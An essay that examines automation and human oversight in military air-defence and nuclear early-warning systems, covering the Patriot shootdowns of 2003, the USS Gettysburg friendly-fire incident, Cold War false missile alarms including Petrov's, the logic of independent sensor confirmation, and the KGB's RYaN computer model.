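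As a result, the operators could not do their one remaining job, which was to catch the software's wrong classifications. They had to know when the software was likely to be wrong and stay alert during the long periods when it was right. Hawley argues that people are poor at this kind of monitoring even with good training. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

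Hawley's views deserve serious attention because he warned the Army about these dangers in a 1992 paper. A senior investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. His views also call for some caution, because someone who has made a prediction may be quick to see it confirmed. Hawley admits that his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make much better than how often or when they will make them.

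His diagnosis also explains some parts of the record better than others. Experts might have questioned a lone anti-radiation missile coming from the direction of friendly aircraft, but the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had no IFF reply and hardly any outside information to settle the question. In the second shootdown, the immediate problem was that the director did not keep track of the mode. Better training might have prevented that, but so might a clear display or a differently worded order.

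### A "substantial success"

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence in the same month of war a "substantial success". Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes, based on evidence from other sensors, and judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

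A serious argument for the automation is that a single missile that got through could have killed far more people than the two mistaken launches did, as the Scud attack on Dhahran had shown. Hawley accepts that stopping a ballistic missile takes more automation than the semi-automatic mode provides, and adds that in a mass attack, operators who trust the software too little could be overwhelmed.

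The success doesn't show that the two shootdowns were necessary to achieve it. The nine missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, though the Board noted that other conditions made them harder to intercept. Hitting them didn't require an unreliable IFF system or criteria so broad that a Tornado could be mistaken for an anti-radiation missile. The Board wrote that Mode IV, the military's encrypted form of IFF, had "performed very poorly". It was puzzled that the same fault had appeared in many exercises and nobody had robustly fixed it.

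The Board recommended giving operators more control, fixing IFF, and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. The last two may be at least as important as the first. Incoming missiles were rare in 2003, but each one left a crew very little time to decide, and an extra person cannot do much in a minute without better information.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Patriot crews launched no more missiles in that campaign, but Iraq also fired no more missiles that they needed to stop, so the campaign did not show how much the added restraint would have weakened the defence against missiles. The Army later added checks on firing decisions and included false targets in training, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow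 the script.

### The USS Gettysburg

Similar weaknesses appeared at sea two decades later. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first hit a jet whose two crew members had just ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. Everyone survived. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, the cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

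The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the sailors expected. People aboard the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Operators labelled the two jets "unknown", and the jets were then mistaken for anti-ship missiles.

IFF should have shown that the jets were friendly, and so should Link 16, a data link through which aircraft and ships exchange their positions and identities. Both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had gone down for about three hours that evening. The investigation, as quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, lists several intermittent IFF faults, including old data that stayed on the screen. The sailors on duty did not know that IFF was not working, so they took the lack of a friendly reply as evidence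 about the jets, when it partly reflected faults in their own equipment.

Other sources of information were weak too. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. An E-2D radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the strike group, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning the evening's attack.

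People elsewhere in the group did not make up for these weaknesses. After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, the battle watch captain went almost five minutes without ordering a ceasefire, Air Force Times reports.

The Navy mostly blamed people. Its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, but does not mention the equipment. The full investigation does, though investigators still concluded that the captain was wrong to fire given all the information available. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), they also faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

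Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, placed more of the blame on software. Before the Navy published its findings, he alleged in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the ship had received a program with serious faults and that nobody had told the crew about them. He wrote that these faults delayed IFF replies, Link 16 messages and reports from the sailors who analyse radar emissions. One operator had received a valid friendly reply from the jet earlier, and another had recognised its radar, but neither got the information across to the captain.

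Eyer relied on unnamed people with knowledge of parts of the incident, so his details should be read with caution, but the Navy has since confirmed part of his account. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown, according to TWZ. This makes the Navy's emphasis on the captain look incomplete, because he could hardly allow for a failure that his own operators did not know about. It does not establish that anyone knowingly withheld the faults from the ship, and the investigators also faulted the crew for failing to understand and reduce the equipment problems when they could have done so.

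In one respect the Gettysburg is a better example of a misleading decision aid than the Patriot shootdowns, because the captain, not an automatic mode, decided to fire. The Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado in 2003 and the Gettysburg's crew in 2024 both treated an aircraft's failure to identify itself as evidence that it was hostile, although neither could tell why it had failed to. The fault was probably in the Tornado's transponder in 2003, and it was in the ship's own systems in 2024.

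One shootdown is too few to estimate how often crews shoot down friendly aircraft. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, and more than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting. But counting only shootdowns would understate the problem, because it leaves out near misses. One person interviewed for TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* said these happen "all the time". The article also reports that a German warship fired on an American MQ-9 drone in the Red Sea in February 2024.

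### The war with Iran

The United States has lost at least four fighters to apparent friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*), but the evidence for counting these losses as air-defence failures is weak.

Three of the four were F-15Es that went down over Kuwait on 2 March, local time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a ground battery, but people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that they suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. The Wall Street Journal reported the same, though TWZ, which relayed the story, could not confirm it independently. The Congressional Research Service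 later listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. That classification does not establish who fired or why.

The fourth was an F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that the US military, in a preliminary assessment, blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. On that account, the mistake was made by an aircrew, not by the crew of a ship or a ground battery. The military has not said what the attacking crew saw on their displays, or whether the F-16 was answering IFF.

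## What stopped false missile warnings from starting a nuclear war?

During the Cold War, American and Soviet computers repeatedly gave false warnings of nuclear missile attacks. Every warning of a nuclear attack on either country has been false, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had a few real missiles among their false alerts. Officers recognised the errors in time, though some of their methods would not have caught a different fault.

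### Half an hour at most

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. American satellites look for the infrared light of its burning motor and compare it with light from earlier launches, but other bright or hot things can look similar. Ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later, so each kind of sensor can check the other. For example, a reflection that fools an infrared sensor gives a radar nothing to track. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called this pairing a fundamental feature of the warning system's design.

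*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) estimates the timeline if Russia fired long-range missiles at the United States and the president wanted to respond before they landed.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers |
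| 9 to 10 | The commander of US nuclear forces briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The president gives an order, and the Pentagon checks the president's identity and transmits it |
| 20 to 27 | Crews verify the order and launch land-based missiles |
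| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The warning teams have about three minutes for their first judgment, and the president has at most seven to decide. Radar confirmation may come as late as minute 15, leaving only two minutes for the decision. A missile from a submarine near the coast would leave less time at every step.

Soviet leaders had similar limits. Their radars gave them up to 15 minutes' warning, and in the early 1980s they added satellites to extend this to about 30.

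### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command there, and his staff checked warnings from Oko, the new satellite system. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more.

The alarm came at a bad time. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, the KGB was using a computer model to track the balance of power with the West, and Soviet leaders worried that a coming NATO exercise might be cover for an invasion.

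Oko's designers had tried to keep reflected sunlight from causing false alarms. Their nine satellites took turns watching American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that most reflected light would pass through a lot of air, which absorbs it. But Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that when the klaxon sounded, the satellite on duty, the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were in a straight line. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors. As one cloud after another caught the light, the computer counted more launches.

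The explanation that sunlight reflecting off clouds caused the false warning is a guess, but the next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle. Sunlight could not cause false warnings from both satellites at the same moment.

Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because it showed only five missiles, and he expected an American attack to be massive. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the new satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. The radar evidence was weak at first, because the radars could detect a missile only in about the last 15 minutes of its flight and would have shown nothing early in a real attack either.

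The small number of missiles reported was better evidence of a false alarm, provided that American planners thought as Petrov expected. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, later judged that the system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect individual launches. This gives some technical support to Petrov's doubts about a small count.

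Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) retells Petrov's account. Maps and consoles were flashing, and an officer on the telephone was shouting at him to stay calm and do his job. Petrov had "a funny feeling" in his gut. The thought that the attack might be real made it harder to pick up the receiver and report a false alarm, but he did.

### Did Petrov prevent a war?

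Other sources support Petrov's claim that the alarm happened. Yuri Votintsev, a general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, described it in his memoirs. A semi-official Russian history also mentions a serious false alarm that year, after which the defence minister spoke sternly to the system's chief designer. That history puts the alarm in July, but the position of the sun fits Petrov's date.

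Almost everything known about what Petrov thought and said that night comes from interviews he gave years later. The accounts also differ on details. According to Daily Kos, an automatic alert reached the General Staff before Petrov could assess the warning, while Forden and colleagues say only that this is possible. They also write that Petrov took no action, though other accounts say he telephoned his superiors. Investigators later questioned his conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for equipment the military had rushed into service. His account of his reasoning may have become tidier with retelling, though none of this is a strong reason to disbelieve him.

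Specialists disagree about whether Petrov's scepticism was all that prevented a war, as the popular version of the story has it. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that an officer who trusted the system might have caused "worldwide thermonuclear war". The online biography *Stanislav Petrov* quotes Blair's view that Soviet leaders, told of an attack and given a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated. It also quotes Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, who says there were at least three more levels of assessment and decision above Petrov.

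Podvig also bases his case on Soviet war plans. The Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. In his view, if a warning had got past every level, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command preparing the forces to strike back, and they would not have launched until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

Podvig's argument is more convincing because it describes the steps between the alarm and a launch, and at each step someone could have noticed that the radars still showed nothing. Petrov stopped the alarm early because he didn't believe it. Nobody knows how frightened leaders would have behaved if he had confirmed the attack, but the alarm would probably still have ended without a launch once no warheads arrived.

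### Thousands of alerts, four serious ones

American records from the same period are much fuller. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analysed the sensor data and sent the results to command posts at the Pentagon, the Pentagon's backup site, and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

When anything looked odd, the duty officers at the four posts held a conference call. From January 1979 to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine calls and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four cases went on to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders. Nobody had ever called the next level of conference, which included the president.

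Two of the four conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar wrongly identified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, joined the conference call at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom wrote that one of three radars had reported the launch with high confidence. He found the call "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left. Even then, there was reason to doubt the warning, because only one radar had reported the missile and its predicted point of impact was 150 nautical miles out at sea.

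On 15 March 1980, a Soviet training exercise included real launches of submarine missiles. The area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when tracking showed that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. A second sensor could not have exposed this alarm as false, because the missiles were real, and only a few more minutes of tracking showed where they were going.

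### Exercise data on live screens

The other two conferences were about attacks that existed only in computers. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a massive Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system, which automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Jimmy Carter.

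Petrov's test would have failed here because the scenario imitated the kind of attack that officers expected. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false. Air-defence fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board.

Sensor data revealed that the warning was false. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites were working normally and detected no launches, and the radars detected no missiles. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed the contradiction within a minute. Brown wrote that the conference had conclusively judged the warning false in under six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's assessment. According to Brown, no nuclear forces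 went on higher alert.

Low tension between the superpowers may also have helped. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, attributes some of the officers' early scepticism to it. Relations were already difficult, but there was no crisis to make a sudden attack seem likely, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan did not come until the following month.

A famous story about this alarm is doubtful. In the story, a telephone call woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m., and he was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned that the attack wasn't real. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces the story to the memoirs of Robert Gates, who was repeating what Brzezinski had told him. Brown didn't mention it in his explanation.

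Investigators never fully explained how the test data had reached the live screens. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a separate test site that cost $16 million.

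Before the site was ready, test data passed as real twice more, although Brown had assured Carter that such an incident could not recur. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that on 5 March a radar's computer identified a simulated target as real, and on 6 March an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position. Neither incident did any harm, because generals were supervising both tests and the organisers had given everyone concerned 72 hours' notice of the second.

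### A chip that inserted 2s

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared these messages replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody reacted. On 3 June the fault lasted longer. The same screen showed two missiles and then quickly 200, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. A few minutes later the screen showed 2,020 long-range missiles. The Pentagon's screen then showed 200 missiles and later 220, all of which had supposedly already landed.

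The officers quickly concluded that the data were wrong. Displays fed directly by the satellites and some of the radars showed no missiles, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed from one command post to another. The officers at NORAD could not help find the fault at first, because their own screen got its data by another route and looked normal, and they could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

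Some procedures made the alarm worse. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any sign of an attack, without first checking it against the sensors. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling one also set off preparations for war, and a flying command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false number appeared, about as long as a missile would have taken to arrive.

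Three days later the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The bomber crews started their engines again, but the officers did not escalate this alarm to a threat assessment conference. NORAD then changed its test messages so that they no longer looked like warnings, and added a display of what it was transmitting. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer, under most conditions, to check NORAD's data against the sensors before alerting the bombers.

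People who studied the alarms disagreed about how dangerous they were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June, and that the bomber alert was a prudent step that would not lead automatically to a nuclear attack. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". In 1985 it told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

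The records support the senators on how far the alarms went. No president had to consider a launch, and several further steps remained. But the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, points out that a false alarm could have coincided with a real Soviet missile test. If the Soviet launches of March 1980 had taken place during the November alarm, some sensors would have shown real missiles, and officers would have had to work out that these were not the missiles on NORAD's screen.

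### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its early flight resembled a submarine-launched missile's. Norway had told Russia about the launch beforehand, but the message had not reached the radar crew. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear command system was activated. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The alarm ended because there was time to track the rocket, and relations between Russia and the West, which were much better than in 1983, probably made it easier to wait.

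### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Officers were right to assume at first that a warning was false, because nuclear attacks are even rarer than the missile attacks that Patriot crews faced in 2003. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate of nuclear attack.

If a system produces one false alarm a year and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, there will be 1,000 false alarms for every real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If a crisis makes an attack 100 times more likely, there will be 100 real alarms for every 1,000 false ones, and the chance rises to 100 in 1,100, or about 9%. An alarm during the crisis is therefore about 90 times more likely to be real, even though the screen looks the same.

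A second sensor that detects every real attack and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 1,000 would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to one. In ordinary times there is also one real alarm, so a confirmed alarm would have a 50% chance of being real. In a crisis there are 100 real alarms, so the chance would be about 99%.

The chance that a confirmed alarm is real is *a* / (*a* + *fq*), where *a* is the number of real attacks a year, *f* is the number of false alarms a year, and *q* is the share of false alarms that the second sensor wrongly confirms.

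A second sensor is just as valuable when it detects nothing. If it would detect 99% of real attacks but detects nothing during an alarm in a crisis, the chance of an attack falls from 9% to about 0.1%. This is roughly what happened in November 1979 and June 1980, when the satellites and radars showed no attack.

Petrov's reasoning works in a similar way. If only one American attack in 100 would have begun with five missiles, while false alarms usually showed a handful, the count alone would have reduced the chance of a real attack from 9% to about 0.1%. The weakness of this reasoning is that it depends on a guess about the enemy's plans.

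### When both sensors share a fault

The second sensor helps this much only if it fails for different reasons from the first. If a fault that affects both sensors causes some of the false alarms, the second sensor will always confirm those, though it will still wrongly confirm only 1 in 1,000 of the others.

| Share of false alarms caused by a common fault | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real, ordinary times | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real, crisis |
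|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 90% |
| 10% | 1% | 50% |
| All | 0.1% | 9% |

If every false alarm comes from a fault that affects both sensors, the second sensor adds nothing. Even if only one false alarm in 100 comes from such a fault, the second sensor's confirmation in ordinary times is much weaker evidence of an attack than it seems, because nearly all the false alarms that pass the check come from these shared faults.

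Officers can easily mistake several screens showing the same warning for several independent sources. In November 1979, command posts in three countries received the same false warning of an attack, all from one computer in Colorado. In June 1980, the command posts showed different numbers of missiles only because a faulty chip was inserting 2s at random. If the chip had sent the same plausible number everywhere, the officers would have had one less reason to doubt the warning, although the sensors would still have shown no missiles.

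People can also share a fault. Hart and Goldwater recommended that the officers who judge whether an attack is under way remain separate from those who would respond to it.

Frequent false alarms create the opposite danger, that officers will ignore a real attack. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that he was determined to prevent this, but GAO found in 1985 that NORAD was still having false events. An officer who dismisses every alarm will almost always be right, but that record does not show whether the officer would recognise a real attack.

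Independent confirmation also takes time. In Blair's timeline, satellites detect the apparent attack in the first minute, but the radars may not confirm or contradict the warning until minute 15. Wright argues that the United States could wait longer, because hundreds of warheads on submarines would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. Supporters of a quick launch reply that Russia could otherwise destroy the land-based missiles in their silos. A president who wants to launch those missiles before Russian warheads arrive may have only two minutes to consider the radar data.

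## Did a Soviet computer model feed the war scare of 1983?

Satellites and radars could warn Soviet leaders of an attack only once missiles were in the air. The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, wanted to know days earlier, while the United States was still preparing. Its programme for this was RYaN, named from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers abroad looked for signs of preparation, and a computer model in Moscow calculated whether the Soviet Union had become weak enough to tempt an attacker.

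Most public information about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board's members read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The National Security Archive got the report released in 2015 after trying for 12 years, but censors had cut many passages, apparently including the sources of several claims about the model.

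### An index of Soviet strength

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The agency reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that it could not evaluate the balance of power without such a model. The advisory board calls the program VRYAN, adding the initial of the Russian word for "surprise".

The database held about 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The software combined everything into one number for Soviet strength, on a scale where the United States always scored 100.

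| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model had reached by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical: below this, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month. Some KGB officers at first expected Soviet technology to raise the score, but the score fell. The advisory board gives no score for 1983.

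Nearly all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the advisory board suspected that a figure from a computer looked scientific to them. The bad news also had some basis, because the Soviet Union kept no bombers ready to take off immediately and had only 15 to 18% of its missile submarines on patrol or on their way. American simulations resembling the Soviet model suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads needed to meet their wartime objectives.

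### What the number left out

The index measured strength, but Soviet leaders wanted to know about intentions. KGB analysts inferred intentions from strength by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively superior. More data on budgets and warheads could not show whether that assumption was true. The United States had not attacked in the late 1940s, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

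The result also depended on how much weight the programmers gave each factor. The real weights are not in the advisory board's report, so the following example uses invented figures. Suppose the Soviet Union scores 80 for military power, 30 for its economy and 40 for political influence, with the United States at 100 on each. The index is the weighted average:

index = 80*m* + 30*e* + 40*p*, where the weights *m*, *e* and *p* add up to 1.

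| Military weight | Economic weight | Political weight | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 62 (safe) |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 52 |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 42 |
| 10% | 70% | 20% | 37 (below critical) |

The facts are the same in every row. Someone who sees only the index cannot tell that the difference between safety and danger comes from an opinion about how much the economy matters. Small errors in the data can also change the result. With the weights in the third row, lowering the economic score from 30 to 26 reduces the index from 42 to 39.6, below the critical threshold. The index also doesn't show which inputs were solid statistics and which were guesses.

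The advisory board criticised American analysts for a similar fault. In 1984 the analysts had told the president, with great confidence, that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and had explained away contrary evidence. The board wanted them to set out each plausible interpretation, with its probability and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. A government might then take precautions against a possibility it thought unlikely, because ignoring it could lead to war.

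### Reports made to order

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was actively preparing for war. He ordered them to make warning of a nuclear attack their top priority. In February 1983 headquarters told its stations in NATO countries to report on the subject every two weeks, even if they had learned nothing new.

The list of warning signs eventually grew to 292. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) lists among them unusually full car parks at the White House, large blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

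Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, described the result as a "vicious circle". In the account that Schaefer, Jones and Fischer quote in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, officers had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it, and their reports alarmed headquarters, which demanded more.

The London station reported a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on the list, and in March 1984 headquarters singled out the report as especially interesting. That month the station also sent a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, a base in England. Its officers had read about the exercise in a British newspaper, but KGB field reports did not usually name specific sources. The advisory board concluded that such reports, which were selective and usually lacked context, tended to confirm what headquarters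 already feared.

A long list also produces some warning signs by chance. If each of 292 signs appeared in 5% of ordinary months, about 15 would appear in an average month. Reports from several capitals would not independently confirm one another, because every station would be looking for the same things.

None of the political officers working on the RYaN programme in London believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. The station also often missed the fortnightly deadline.

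*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Markus Wolf, 1984) records that in August 1984 a Soviet general, Lev Shapkin, warned East German intelligence against being deceived by the large number of indicators. About a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always ready, so a real attack might not produce all the listed signs. The KGB did not give its field units the full list, partly to avoid getting boilerplate reports.

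It is less clear how the officers' reports affected the index. The advisory board writes that even innocuous items entered the database. But Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no sign in the East German papers that the services had given the indicators numerical weights or specified how many of them would predict an attack. The strength index and the list of warning signs may have been largely separate projects that shared a name. That would help explain why the board describes a computer model in use since 1979, while Miles describes a research project still unfinished in 1983.

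### The dispute over Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. In the script, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons. The staff tried out new release procedures and moved imaginary forces from normal readiness to general alert.

Soviet planners expected any surprise attack to begin under cover of a large exercise, and tension had risen since Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner in September.

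According to the advisory board, the Soviet Union and its allies reacted on an unparalleled scale. They made more than 36 intelligence flights, and Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Most other flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. On 8 or 9 November, KGB headquarters told its stations in Western Europe to report on an increased alert at American bases.

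The advisory board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found the depth of their concern hard to gauge. American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

Nate Jones, a researcher at the National Security Archive, has gone further, writing that the Soviet Union was actively preparing for a real surprise attack. In his commentary on the East German papers, he notes that the exercises that autumn would have matched several items on the KGB's list. The United States had flown 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence, staff had put on protective suits, and NATO had changed the format of its nuclear messages. This shows how people using a checklist could mistake an exercise for an attack, but not that anyone did. The catalogue Jones uses also dates from a year after the exercises.

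Miles thinks Soviet leaders never took the danger seriously. An East German military report written before the exercise described its script in detail and noted that the nuclear escalation did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers were also listening to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire.

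The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. Several senior officials, including Mikhail Gorbachev, later said the exercise had never come to their attention. Miles adds that officers had quickly dismissed the satellite false alarm that September, which would be surprising if they had been expecting an attack.

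Miles traces most of the case for a near-war back to Gordievsky, and notes that nobody has found the telegram about American bases in the archives. But Gordievsky's testimony does not account for the air force measures, some of which American intelligence observed at the time. Miles interprets the measures partly as a signal to Washington that the Soviet Union was ready to respond. That interpretation fits poorly with the advisory board's finding that Soviet commanders ordered many of them in secret.

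The two accounts also disagree about when the alert ended. The advisory board writes that it was over by 11 November, the last day of the exercise. Miles says it ended on 9 November, just as the script reached the use of nuclear weapons. If Miles is right, Soviet commanders relaxed when a disguised attack would have been most likely.

The advisory board had few Soviet sources, and Miles relies partly on interviews with former officials who had reason to present themselves as calm. Miles has stronger evidence about the political leaders because he has records of what the Politburo discussed, but the advisory board has better evidence about the air units. Some commanders may have prepared for an attack as a precaution while their political leaders did not expect one.

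Even if the Soviet alert was only a precaution, it could have become dangerous if the United States had raised its own readiness in response. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, noticed the alert and recommended against doing so. The advisory board later wrote that the officers in charge had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

### From the index to a decision

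The most alarming claim about the model is that the Soviet Union would have attacked first within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. The claim appears next to a censored passage in the advisory board's report, so readers cannot tell who made it or what it was based on. The lowest score the report gives is 45. The board found no evidence that the model was tied to military plans or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its results. It wrote that the model's influence on the Politburo's thinking was "not clear".

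Soviet forces became readier for war in these years. Some submarines that had needed up to four hours to launch their missiles before 1980 could do so within 20 minutes by the middle of the decade. In January 1983 the armed forces introduced a special alert condition for a surprise attack in progress. Fear of an American first strike probably contributed to these changes, but Soviet leaders had reasons for it that did not depend on a computer. The new American missiles were accurate, and those bound for Europe would cut the warning time.

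Soviet leaders' private statements were often less alarming than RYaN's premise. Two months after ordering KGB officers to make warning of an attack their priority, Andropov told the head of East German state security that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason.

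The best-documented part of the feedback loop is the exchange between KGB headquarters and its stations, and the clearest examples come from spring 1984, after Able Archer. The advisory board believed that the reports also made the leaders more anxious. This is plausible because the KGB's senior officers repeated the warnings in their speeches. However, no released record shows the Politburo making a decision because of the index or the reports.

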